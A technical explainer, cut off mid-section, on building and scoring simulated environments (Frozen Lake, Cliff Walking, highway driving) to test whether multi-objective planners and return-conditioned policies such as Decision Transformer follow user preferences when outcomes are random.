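# Simulated environments for testing planners that follow user preferences when outcomes are uncertain

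## What does it mean to plan by a user's preferences when outcomes are uncertain?

Planning by a user's preferences means choosing actions that match how a particular person wants to trade off competing goals. For example, a driver on a busy highway may want to arrive both quickly and safely. Overtaking a slow truck would get her there sooner but expose her to some risk, and how much depends on what the surrounding drivers do over the next few seconds, which she cannot know. Someone late for a flight might sensibly overtake where she would hang back, so software that drives for both of them should weigh speed against risk differently for each.

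Researchers test such software in simulated environments, programs that compute what happens after each action. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) simulate a heavy truck on a three-lane highway among cars and other trucks. At each step the software picks one of eight manoeuvres: keep a gap of one, two or three seconds to the vehicle ahead, speed up or slow down by 1 m/s, hold the current settings, or change lane to the left or right. An episode (one complete run) ends when the truck reaches its target, crashes or runs out of time.

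### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In the truck simulator, a state contains the truck's position, speed and lane, and the relative positions and speeds of the vehicles within sensor range. A transition is stochastic when the same state and action can lead to different next states. For example, the same lane change from the same state may leave the truck with open road or behind a braking car, because the other vehicles behave partly at random. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

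An ordinary MDP gives one number as the reward for each step, so somebody has to decide beforehand how many seconds saved are worth one near miss. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method. An engineer guesses at rewards and penalties, watches what the system does, and adjusts them until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer thus makes a choice that should have been the user's, after seeing only a few of the possible trade-offs.

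In a multi-objective MDP (MOMDP), the reward is a list with a separate number for each objective. The truck's list has three entries, all in money: revenue for reaching the target minus the cost of any collision, the driver's pay for the elapsed time, and the energy bill. The last two are negative.

When each outcome is valued by a list of numbers, one per objective, there is often no single best outcome. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives the example of three outcomes worth (0,10), (5,5) and (10,0), where switching from any one to another improves one objective and worsens the other. Outcomes like these form the Pareto front, the set of achievable outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. An outcome of (4,4) would not be on this front, since (5,5) is better on both objectives.

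A planner needs information about the user to choose from the Pareto front. A utility function turns a list of objective values into one number that expresses how much the user values it. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, with preference weights that are non-negative and add up to one. Hayes and colleagues point out that a weighted sum is natural when every objective is a good with a market price. It is less natural elsewhere, and it can miss outcomes on the front that a user would prefer. For example, if the achievable outcomes are (0,10), (4,4) and (10,0), all three are on the front. Whatever the weights, (4,4) scores exactly 4 and one of the other two scores at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects (4,4), even for a user who would hate to get zero on any objective. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective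 reinforcement learning*, acknowledge this limit but use weights, as most of the field does, because they are easy to compute with and easy to read.

### Planners and learned policies

A planner, in the strict sense, chooses actions by computing their likely consequences. If it has the full table of transition probabilities, it can compute them exactly. Value iteration, the textbook method, repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states that might follow, until the values converge. This method requires a finite and fairly small set of states.

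Often no such table is available, but a simulator can produce one possible next state on request. Monte Carlo tree search uses these samples to simulate many possible futures from the current state, most of them along the branches that look promising.

The remaining option is to do the work beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a system acts in the environment over many episodes and adjusts its policy according to the rewards, so that at run time it only has to look up or compute an action. A preference-conditioned policy takes the user's preference as an extra input. Pathare and colleagues trained one for their truck, and a change of weights changes how it drives without any retraining. (Whether a policy of this kind really follows the weights is a separate matter, for which de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose rank correlation, since the usual hypervolume score can miss a policy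 that ignores them.)

Researchers run all of these approaches in the same environments. The Farama Foundation's *Agent Examples* page for highway-env, a driving simulator that the foundation hosts, shows value iteration, Monte Carlo tree search and a learned neural-network policy on the same highway task. The comparison is not quite equal because value iteration cannot handle the simulator directly. It runs on a simplified model in which every other car keeps its speed and lane, a bias that can cause mistakes, according to the page.

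### Average outcomes or single outcomes

Once outcomes are random, a utility function alone does not settle which policy is best. One also has to decide whether to apply it before or after averaging. The scalarised expected return (SER) takes the average outcome over many episodes and then computes its utility:

$$\mathrm{SER}(\pi) = u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{g}]\big)$$

The expected scalarised return (ESR) computes the utility of each episode and then averages the utilities:

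$$\mathrm{ESR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(\mathbf{g})\big]$$

In both, $\pi$ is the policy, $u$ is the utility function, and $\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{r}_0 + \gamma \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma^2 \mathbf{r}_2 + \cdots$ is the list of totals for one episode. Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the list of rewards at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything random while the agent follows $\pi$, including the starting state.

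Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to explain the difference between SER and ESR. If her employer is relaxed about starting times, early days make up for late ones and she should plan by SER. If the employer fines her each time she is late, every journey counts and she should plan by ESR. The two formulas always agree when utility is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. They can differ only when utility is non-linear.

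A small two-step problem in *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows how far SER and ESR can differ. Its utility function adds the logarithms of the two objective totals, so it ranks outcomes by the product of the totals. One action gives a balanced outcome with a product of 16. The other two actions are lopsided, each in favour of a different objective, and each has a product of 9. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the lopsided actions has average totals whose product is 25, so SER prefers the coin toss. But every episode under that policy has a product of 9, so ESR prefers the balanced action, which no weighted sum of the totals would have picked.

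For a driver, ESR looks like the better fit to safety, because a good average does not make up for a crash. But ESR may still be too coarse. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe a further criterion that applies the utility function to the reward at every step and then adds up the results. In their example of a car hitting something, the risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so a long series of gentle bumps is not equivalent to one violent collision. They argue that a single problem may need several of these criteria at once. For example, a worker may handle toxic substances that do harm through a large dose in a day, the total over a month and the average over years.

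### When the best action depends on past rewards

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, use a two-step example to show a difficulty that non-linear utility creates for planning. The first step gives a reward of (4,0) or (0,4) with equal chance, whatever the agent does, and always leads to the same state. In that state the agent chooses between a reward of (0,4) and a reward of (4,0), and the episode ends. Utility is the smaller of the two objectives' total rewards, so this user wants fairness between the objectives, and the criterion is ESR.

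An agent that remembers the first payment picks the opposite one next. It picks (0,4) after (4,0) and (4,0) after (0,4), so the total is always (4,4) and its score is 4 per episode.

Without memory, the agent can use only the current state, which is identical in both cases. If it always picks (4,0), half its episodes end at (4,4) with a utility of 4 and half end at (8,0) with a utility of 0, for an average of 2. Always picking (0,4) gives the same average by symmetry. Tossing a coin also averages 2, because the coin matches the first payment half the time.

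The coin-tossing agent would look much better under SER. Its average total is (4,4), so SER gives it a full score of 4 while ESR gives it 2, for exactly the same behaviour. (In other problems, Vamplew and Foale note, an agent can need memory under SER as well.)

The trouble is that standard planning methods split the value of a plan into the reward so far plus the best that can still follow. With non-linear utility that split is invalid, since the utility of a sum is not the sum of the utilities. The usual repair is an augmented state, which joins the environment's state to the accumulated reward

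$$\mathbf{r}_t^{acc} = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \mathbf{r}_i .$$

Kim and colleagues then replace the reward for each step with the change in utility that the step produces. After a first payment of (4,0), the utility is still 0. Choosing (0,4) next raises it to 4, while choosing (4,0) again leaves it at 0, so the right choice now has the higher immediate reward. Over an episode these changes add up to the final utility, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again, but with many more states. When utility is a weighted sum, the change from each step does not depend on earlier steps, so the extra memory is unnecessary.

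Memory can also be unnecessary when the environment is deterministic or gives no reward until the last step, because the accumulated reward is then the same every time the agent reaches a given state. A test environment with either property will therefore not reveal that a planner lacks the memory it would need elsewhere.

Vamplew and Foale conclude that a policy that depends on accumulated reward needs the reward signal for as long as it runs, even after all learning has stopped, unlike an ordinary single-objective policy. They say earlier work had overlooked this. The requirement is not a problem in a simulator, where the reward is always available, but it may be serious on a physical robot. Researchers have trained robots using thermal cameras and motion-capture equipment to measure the reward, and few users would want to install that equipment at home.

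One could train a model to predict the reward and feed its predictions to the policy. Vamplew and Foale extend their example to show how this can go wrong. The model learns to predict a reward of (2,2) for the first step, which is the correct average but never the reward the agent actually receives. A policy that relies on this prediction cannot tell which reward it received, so its average falls back to 2. If the agent also has a safe option at the start that always yields a total of (3,3), the best choice depends on which rewards the policy sees. With the true rewards, the gamble is worth 4 and the agent should take it. With only predictions, the gamble is worth 2 and the safe option is better. They advise training the policy on the predicted rewards from the outset if the true ones will be missing later.

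### The forms a preference can take

Utility functions are a convenient theory of what users want, but few people could write theirs down. The experiments let the user, or a program in the user's place, express a preference in various more practical ways:

- Weights: the user says how much each objective counts, for example 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for speed.
- Thresholds: the user sets a level that one objective must reach before the others matter.
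- Risk budgets: the user caps a cost signal that stands for danger and can move the cap, as in Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*.
- Ranked goals: the user orders possible outcomes from better to worse and may leave some pairs unranked, as in Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*.
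- Target returns: the user names the totals to reach and the number of steps to reach them in, which is how Reymond and colleagues steer their network.
- Pairwise comparisons: the user looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, a role that a scripted program fills in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Some systems let users express their tolerance for risk as a single number. The planner in *MoMo* (2026) accepts a value between 0 and 1 at run time, and lower values should give less risky routes.

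Weights imply an exchange rate between objectives, which a ranking of goals lacks. This omission is a bigger problem when outcomes are random. Rahmani and colleagues observe that in a stochastic environment, even a deterministic policy produces a spread of outcomes. Knowing that a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C does not reveal whether she would take an even chance of A or C over a certain B.

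### The software interface

Many of these environments share one programming interface, a major reason researchers can run such different methods on the same task. The interface comes from Gymnasium, an open-source library that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe in *Gymnasium* (2024) as the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym. Its two main functions are `reset`, which draws a starting state at random and begins an episode, and `step`, which takes an action, draws the next state from the transition probabilities and moves the simulation there.

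According to the Farama Foundation's *Env* page, `step` returns an observation of the new state, the reward, flags for termination and truncation, and diagnostic information. It does not return the probabilities of the possible outcomes, so an agent that uses only `step` sees one sampled outcome at a time and has to infer the risks from experience.

The termination and truncation flags can change how cautious the best policy is. Termination means that the task has ended, and truncation means that time ran out. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car. If the finish line terminates the episode, the best policy may cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because the agent doesn't account for anything after the finish. If the finish line only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it loses a little time but drives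 more safely. The best policy could therefore differ between two simulators with identical roads and preference weights if one terminates the episode at the finish line and the other truncates it.

Plain Gymnasium returns the reward as a single number. MO-Gymnasium, a companion library from the Farama Foundation, keeps the same interface but returns an array with one entry per objective. A wrapper, or layer of code around the environment, can then apply the user's weights. The LinearReward wrapper, described on the Farama Foundation's *Wrappers* page, multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results, so any single-objective method can run on the task unchanged. (The weights in the library's example, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, add up to 1.2. Dividing each by 1.2 would give proper preference weights without changing the best policy.) This wrapper doesn't work for non-linear utility under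 SER or ESR, because it reduces the array to a single number at every step. The experimenter has to keep the arrays and add them up over the episode.

### What a suitable environment must contain

An environment is a good test of preference weights only if its objectives conflict, and accepting weights as input is not enough. If the quickest lane is also the safest, every user wants the same thing, and a system that ignores the preference entirely will get a perfect score.

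The uncertainty also has to change the best choice. Suppose overtaking gains 10 points for speed, but with probability $p$ it causes a near miss that loses 100 points for safety. Staying put scores zero on both. For a user who weights speed and safety equally, overtaking is worth $5 - 50p$ on average, so it is better than staying put only when $p$ is below 0.1. For a user with a weight of 0.8 on speed, it is worth $8 - 20p$, so it is better whenever $p$ is below 0.4. At $p = 0.2$, the planner should overtake for the second user but not the first. A planner that considers only the likeliest outcome would expect a clean pass, overtake for both, and fail the test. At $p = 0.05$, overtaking is the right choice for both users, so the same faulty planner would pass even though the traffic is still random.

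## Where does the randomness in a simulator come from, and how can it mislead a planner?

In the overtaking example, a near miss had a probability $p$. Simulators can produce such probabilities by adding noise at every step, drawing a hidden value once per episode, starting each episode in a random state, or including other agents whose behaviour the planner cannot know. A planner can learn more about some of these sources than others by watching, so they require different kinds of caution.

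### Four sources of randomness

Some simulators draw new random noise at every step. In Frozen Lake, a small grid world in Gymnasium, a player crosses the ice and may slip sideways on any move. By watching many moves, a planner can learn how often slips happen, but not whether the player will slip on the next move. It has to allow for a slip on every move beside a hole, however long it has been playing.

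A hidden value stays the same for the whole episode, so a planner can gather evidence about it. Suppose an experimenter gave each episode of Frozen Lake good or bad ice with equal chance, and a move went in the intended direction three times in four on good ice but one time in three on bad ice. After three moves in a row that go as intended, the probability of good ice is about 92%. A sensible planner would keep away from holes at first, then take a shorter route once the ice seemed good. The wind in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, also depends on a value that the simulator draws at the start. But some hidden values are revealed too late to use. In the version of Blackjack on EnvPool's *Toy Text* page, the dealer's face-down card stays hidden until the player has stopped drawing, so the player can only hedge against it.

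A planner doesn't need to hedge against a random starting state it can see. In Taxi, another grid world, the taxi and its passenger start in random places, but the planner observes both before its first move. It needs a policy that covers every start, because a memorised list of actions will fail. The same random draw can be visible to one planner and hidden from another. For example, the robot simulator ManiSkill can vary the shape, position and texture of objects at each reset, according to its page *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation*. A robot whose camera sees only the front of an object still has to estimate the shape of the back.

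Other agents are harder to plan for, because they may react to what the planner does. Watching a driver reveals something about her habits (highway-env, for example, has hidden driver settings), but not what she will do when someone cuts in front of her. The planner has to decide whether to prepare for the other agents' average behaviour or their worst. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites a chess experiment in which a planner that treated its opponent as an unknown part of the environment played far worse than one that treated it as an adversary.

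### Frozen Lake: how rewards change the best route

The standard Frozen Lake map has 16 tiles, four of them holes. An episode ends when the player reaches the goal, falls into a hole or has made 100 moves. According to Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* page, the player moves in the intended direction with a probability called the success rate, and otherwise slips to one side or the other with equal probability, never backwards. The default success rate is 1/3, so all three directions are equally likely. With a success rate of 3/4, the probability of slipping to each side is 1/8.

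By default, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the rewards can't express a user's preferences. Version 1.2.1 of Gymnasium, from September 2025, made the success rate and the rewards adjustable, according to its release notes (Gymnasium, 2026). An experimenter can now set separate rewards for reaching the goal, a hole or a tile of ice. A negative reward for ice acts as a penalty for each step.

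A map of four tiles is enough to show the effect. The start S is at the top left, with ice F to its right, a hole H below it and the goal G diagonally opposite:

```
S F
H G
```

Suppose the success rate is 3/4. The player can leave the start in two sensible ways. She can walk right, which works with probability 3/4. With probability 1/8 she slips upwards, bumps into the edge of the map and stays put, and with probability 1/8 she falls into the hole. Or she can keep pushing up against the edge until a slip carries her to the right. Each push has only a 1/8 chance of doing so, but can never send her down into the hole.

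Let $c$ be the cost of each step that ends on ice, $h$ the penalty for the hole, and $V_S$ and $V_F$ the expected total reward from the start and from the top-right tile. From the top-right tile, the player heads down:

$$V_F = \tfrac34 + \tfrac18(V_S - c) + \tfrac18(V_F - c)$$

From the start, the two options give

$$V_S = \tfrac34(V_F - c) + \tfrac18(V_S - c) - \tfrac18 h \quad \text{(straight)}$$

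$$V_S = \tfrac18(V_F - c) + \tfrac78(V_S - c) \quad \text{(edge)}$$

Ignoring the limit on moves, the solutions are $V_S = (36 - 61c - 7h)/43$ for the straight route and $V_S = 1 - 29c/3$ for the edge route. The better route depends on the rewards:

| Goal, hole, ice | Straight | Edge | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 | Edge |
| 1, 0, −0.05 | 0.77 | 0.52 | Straight |
| 1, −2, −0.05 | 0.44 | 0.52 | Edge |

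The straight route takes about 2.4 moves on average and ends in the hole 16% of the time. The edge route takes about 10.7 moves and never ends in the hole. With a small penalty for each move, a user in a hurry should take the straight route. If she also assigns a penalty of 2 to falling in, she should take the edge route instead. A tester can therefore compute the right route for each user and check whether the planner finds it.

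The same map is a much poorer test at the default success rate of 1/3. Pushing against the edge then moves the player right one time in three, as often as walking straight does, so the riskier straight walk is no faster. With no penalty for falling into a hole, walking straight becomes the better choice only when the penalty per step exceeds 1/6. With a step penalty that large, the player is better off falling in, because that ends the episode and stops the penalties. An experimenter who adds a step penalty but forgets the hole penalty may end up rewarding falls.

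### Cliff Walking and sticky actions

Cliff Walking has a similar trade-off on a larger, 4-by-12 grid. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, with a cliff between them. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* page lists a reward of −1 for an ordinary step and −100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends the player back to the start. Without slipping, the best route runs right along the edge and takes 13 steps. With the slippery option on (it is off by default), the player moves in the intended direction or to either side of it, each with probability 1/3. Every move along the edge then has a one-in-three chance of a fall, so it makes sense to walk further from the cliff.

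The documentation of such options can be out of date. The Cliff Walking page still describes the task as "not stochastic", although the current version has the slippery option. A rainy version of Taxi, which Gymnasium added in June 2025, did not behave as documented until a correction in April 2026. Comparing results on these tasks therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

Atari games, a common test for learning agents, have no randomness of their own. According to the *Environments* page of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software for running the games, an agent can do very well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, ALE uses sticky actions. On each frame, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new choice. According to ALE's *Environment Specifications* page, this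 value comes from *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) and was the highest at which human players noticed no lag.

In the current versions of the games, each choice lasts for four frames, so the chance that it has no effect is $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%. Sticky actions mostly cause a short delay, which is enough to spoil a memorised sequence but probably doesn't often force an agent to choose between a fast option and a safe one. They are therefore a weak test of whether an agent follows a preference.

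### Copying the random numbers

A simulator gets its random numbers from a generator, a small program that computes each number from an internal state. Two generators in the same state produce the same numbers from then on. This can mislead planners that copy the simulator to try out actions, as Monte Carlo tree search does. If the copy includes the generator's state, the planner can predict noise that should be unpredictable. For example, if the player sometimes slips at random, the player in the copy slips exactly when the real player is about to.

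On the four-tile lake, this effectively removes the slipping. For any given random number, the four actions lead in four different directions, so a planner that tries all four in copies of the simulator can always find the one that moves it the right way. It moves right, then down, and scores 0.95 with the rewards in the last row of the table, where the best score without knowing the slips in advance is 0.52. It would also take this route whatever the hole penalty, so the test would not show how it handles a cautious user.

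This mistake is easy to make. For example, the tree-search library gymcts has a wrapper that plans on deep copies of the environment, and its *FrozenLake 6x6* notebook uses that wrapper. In Python, a deep copy normally duplicates the random number generator too. This is harmless when slipping is off, but on slippery ice each copy needs a fresh seed, the number that sets a generator's starting state.

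Some software makes the mistake less likely. Shimmy, a compatibility library, saves the state of an Atari game without its random number generator unless the programmer asks for both. Gymnasium's FuncEnv, a planning interface, keeps the generator separate from the environment's state. A tester can also give the copies new seeds and run the planner again. If the score drops sharply, the planner was probably foreseeing the noise.

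A planner can legitimately reuse random numbers as long as they are its own and not the ones the test will use next. Veness, Lanctot and Bowling studied reuse as a way to make tree search more accurate. When a planner compares two actions using the same random numbers, less of the difference between their results is due to chance.

### Testing on too few seeds

The results of a test on a few seeds may be mostly luck. On the four-tile lake, the straight route ends in the hole 16% of the time, but a tester who runs only five episodes has a 41% chance of seeing no fall. She might then recommend the route to a cautious user as quick and safe. Testers need more episodes to detect rarer accidents.

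For learned policies, training is also a source of randomness. The same method can produce a good policy from one seed and a poor one from another. Running a single trained policy for thousands of episodes will not reveal this, so the experimenter also has to repeat the training with different seeds.

### Asking for a target return

A planner with copied random numbers can predict chance outcomes exactly. Some learned policies have a related flaw, which is that they act as if chance outcomes will be favorable. They take as input a target return, the total reward the user would like, and imitate past episodes that reached it. The network of Reymond and colleagues works this way, with a target for each objective. The best-known example is Decision Transformer (2021), which uses the same type of neural network as language models.

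Decision Transformer learns from recorded episodes. Each recorded step is labeled with the total reward that followed it, and the network learns to predict the action from that label and the events so far. To use the network, the user sets a target for the total reward. The network outputs the action that usually went with such a total in the recordings, and the software subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives.

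Copying the actions from recorded successes makes sense in a deterministic environment, because the same actions produce the same result. When outcomes are random, some of those successes were due to luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, argued that the usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated robots, did not reveal this problem because they are nearly deterministic. They built three tasks to expose it.

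The simplest is a gambling task with three actions. A safe action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose 2.5 and 5 on average, although the milder one pays 1 half the time. The recordings come from a policy that chose among the three at random. Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Among the recorded episodes that paid 1, the share in which the agent took the milder gamble is

$$P(\text{gamble} \mid \text{return} = 1) = \frac{\frac13 \cdot \frac12}{\frac13 \cdot \frac12 + \frac13 \cdot 1} = \frac13 .$$

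The policy therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is $\frac23 \cdot 1 + \frac13 \cdot (-2.5) = -0.17$. The user asked for a return she could have had with certainty, but she loses money on average. More data would not help, because the episodes that the policy imitates don't include the losing gambles.

The Connect Four task has an opponent that plays perfectly, except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. The agent moves first and can always win by playing well, but it can win faster by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column if the opponent doesn't block. Half the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player and half from one that plays only in the rightmost column. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

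In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides tiles around a board to merge equal ones, and a new tile appears in a random place after each move. Paster and colleagues shortened the game so that it ends with a reward of 1 when the player makes a 128 tile. Their recordings mix random play with games by a trained expert.

They compared Decision Transformer with their own method, ESPER, and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the average future reward of each action. The highest possible average on every task is 1, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds:

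| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 ± 0.24 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.05 |
| CQL | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.09 |
| ESPER | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

These are each method's best scores after tuning the target. The Connect Four result for Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the paper's text gives an average of no more than 0.2. A simpler network trained in the same way scored 0.24, which is closer to the figure in the text than to the one in the table. The gambling result is the clearest of the three, since it follows from the arithmetic. On 2048, Paster and colleagues also found that the return-conditioned agent did no better when trained on all five million steps than on 5% of the recordings.

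### How ESPER removes the luck

To change the labels, ESPER first sorts the recorded episodes into groups with a neural network. The network's training has two competing aims: an episode's group should help to predict the agent's actions, but it should not help a second network to predict what the environment does next. Won and lost gambles therefore end up in the same group, because only the environment's response separates them. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with its group's average and trains a policy on these new labels. In the gambling task, the labels become 1, −2.5 and −5, so a request for a return of 1 leads to the safe action.

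Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, a policy that imitates past successes can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an episode reached the target gives no extra information about the environment's random outcomes. Total return usually fails this condition when outcomes are random.

The repair also gives the user more control. By changing the target, a user could make ESPER win or lose at Connect Four almost at will, or win anywhere from 30% to 80% of its games of 2048. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to settings. It also labels each group with its average return, whereas someone with a non-linear utility who plans by ESR would need the group's average utility, which Paster and colleagues did not test.

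### The same fault on the road

Villaflor and colleagues found the same optimism in simulated driving. They explain it with a choice between two actions. One gives a return of 10 or −10 with equal chance, for an average of 0, and the other gives 6 or 4, for an average of 5. A policy asked for a return of 10, the highest in its data, always takes the first action.

In the simplest driving task, a car follows another along a straight road. Half the time the car in front brakes hard at the last moment, and half the time it speeds away. The follower cannot tell which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. With its target set to the highest return in the data, Decision Transformer crashed every time the car in front braked, and its average return was 28.5. With the target set to the average return of the best recorded driver, it never crashed, but it drove too timidly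 and scored 68.9. Tuning the target by hand raised the score to 73.4. The target therefore implicitly controlled risk, so a user who asked for more distance would also have got more crashes.

Their own method, SPLT, learns one model of the car's possible behaviours and another of how the surrounding traffic may respond. It predicts the return $\hat R_{ij}$ for each behaviour $i$ and response $j$, with at most 256 combinations, and picks the behaviour with the best worst case:

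$$\max_i \min_j \hat R_{ij}$$

SPLT scored 78.5 without a crash, close to the best recorded driver's 78.6. But SPLT's rule replaces optimism with pessimism, and the user can't choose between them. If the first action above yielded 100 or 3, SPLT would still choose the action that yields 6 or 4, because its worst case is one point better.

The results in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, are less clear. In a town that was not in the training data, SPLT completed 96.3% of its routes, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points over three seeds. Decision Transformer completed 92.0% when given the highest return as its target, but its standard deviation was 7.1 points, so three seeds are too few to be sure of the difference. With a hand-tuned target, it completed 96.0%. Implicit Q-Learning, which learns the value of actions instead of imitating successes, completed the most routes, at 99.0%,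 and also drove faster.

### Later explanations and repairs

*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the target return with a target advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average action in the same state. It estimates this advantage with a learned value function that averages over what may happen next, so a lucky win no longer makes a bad gamble look good.

Work from 2026 attributes the fault to a mismatch between what the policy imitates and what the user wants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that asking for a high return favours actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high average. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exactly imitating successful episodes can never lower the probability of success, even in a random environment. But when the actions have similar chances of success,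 imitation changes the policy very little. For example, if two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the recorded policy chose them equally often, imitation closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

This guarantee covers only the chosen definition of success, so the failures above can still occur. In Villaflor and colleagues' two-action example, if success means a return of 10, a policy that picks between the actions at random succeeds a quarter of the time and has an average return of 2.5. Imitating its successes raises the success rate to a half but lowers the average return to 0.

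Demanding targets can still be useful up to a point. Russo gives an example with 100 actions, of which 99 have volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one has steady rewards averaging 0.9. A moderately high threshold for success picks out the steady action well. If the threshold is too high, the volatile actions pass it more often than the steady one, and the average reward falls.

Russo also describes a definition of success that avoids the mismatch. The experimenter rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In the two-action example, the risky action then succeeds half the time and the steady one three quarters of the time. A policy that imitates the successes chooses the steady action 60% of the time, which raises the average return from 2.5 to 3, compared with a best possible 5. Russo leaves open whether repeating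 the step eventually reaches the best policy, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses that question. The same argument should work with a user's utility in place of the return, provided the policy takes the rewards so far as input. Each round of imitation would then raise the ESR or leave it unchanged.

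## How is it measured whether a planner followed the preference?

Researchers borrowed most of their scores from multi-objective optimisation, which aims to find a good set of solutions for somebody to choose from. A preference-conditioned policy also selects a solution for the user, so a tester has to check both how good the solutions are and whether each user gets the one that fits their preference.

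### Five scores on one small example

Suppose a driving planner has three policies, whose average outcomes for speed and safety are (10,2) for the fast policy, (7,7) for the middle one and (2,10) for the safe one. Three users weight speed and safety by (0.8,0.2), (0.5,0.5) and (0.2,0.8). The first user should get the fast policy, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 to her. The second should get the middle policy, worth 7, and the third should get the safe one, worth 8.4.

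An obedient planner does this. A careless planner has the same three policies but ignores the weights when it picks one. This time it drives safely for the first user, fast for the second and in between for the third. A fixed planner has only one policy, with an outcome of (8,8), and uses it for every user.

Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of outcomes $S$ dominates, measured from a reference point $\mathbf{r}$:

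$$\mathrm{HV}(S) = \mathrm{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v}\in S}[\mathbf{r},\mathbf{v}]\Big)$$

With the reference point at (0,0), each outcome marks out a rectangle, and the three overlapping rectangles cover an area of 2 × 10 + 5 × 7 + 3 × 2 = 61. The weights don't appear in the formula, so the obedient and careless planners both score 61. The fixed planner scores 64 and looks better than either. If the tester moves the reference point to (−10,−10), the obedient and careless planners both score 361, and the fixed planner scores only 324.

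Hayes and colleagues object that a gain in hypervolume has no clear meaning for a user. In their example of a dam that must supply water without causing floods, one round of training almost doubled the expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%.

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring outcomes:

$$\mathrm{Sp}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|-1}\sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|-1}\big(S_j(i)-S_j(i+1)\big)^2$$

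Here $S_j(i)$ is the $i$-th value in the sorted list for objective $j$. The sorted values for both speed and safety are 2, 7 and 10, with gaps of 5 and 3, so the sparsity is (25 + 9 + 25 + 9)/2 = 34. Lower sparsity is supposed to be better because users get a finer choice. This formula doesn't include the weights either. Even so, *PCHC* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to follow preferences, names hypervolume and sparsity as the two common metrics.

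Expected utility does include the weights. In the version that Hayes and colleagues give, each user gets the best outcome in the set:

$$\mathrm{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in S}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\Big]$$

This comes to (8.4 + 7 + 8.4)/3 = 7.93 for both the obedient and careless planners, because the formula is computed as if the planner always picked correctly. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) and the benchmark *BEAVER* (2025) replace the maximum with $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}$, where $\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the outcome the planner actually delivers for weights $\mathbf{w}$. The careless planner then drops to 5.53. But the fixed planner scores 8.00 on both versions and still beats the obedient one, because it gives the second user 1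 point more than the obedient planner does and the other two only 0.4 less each.

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) adds a score called episodic dominance, the share of preferences for which one episode of a method is worth at least as much as one episode of another method. If every episode equaled the averages above, the fixed planner would do at least as well as the obedient one for only one user in three.

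Cosine similarity compares the direction of the weights with the direction of the outcome:

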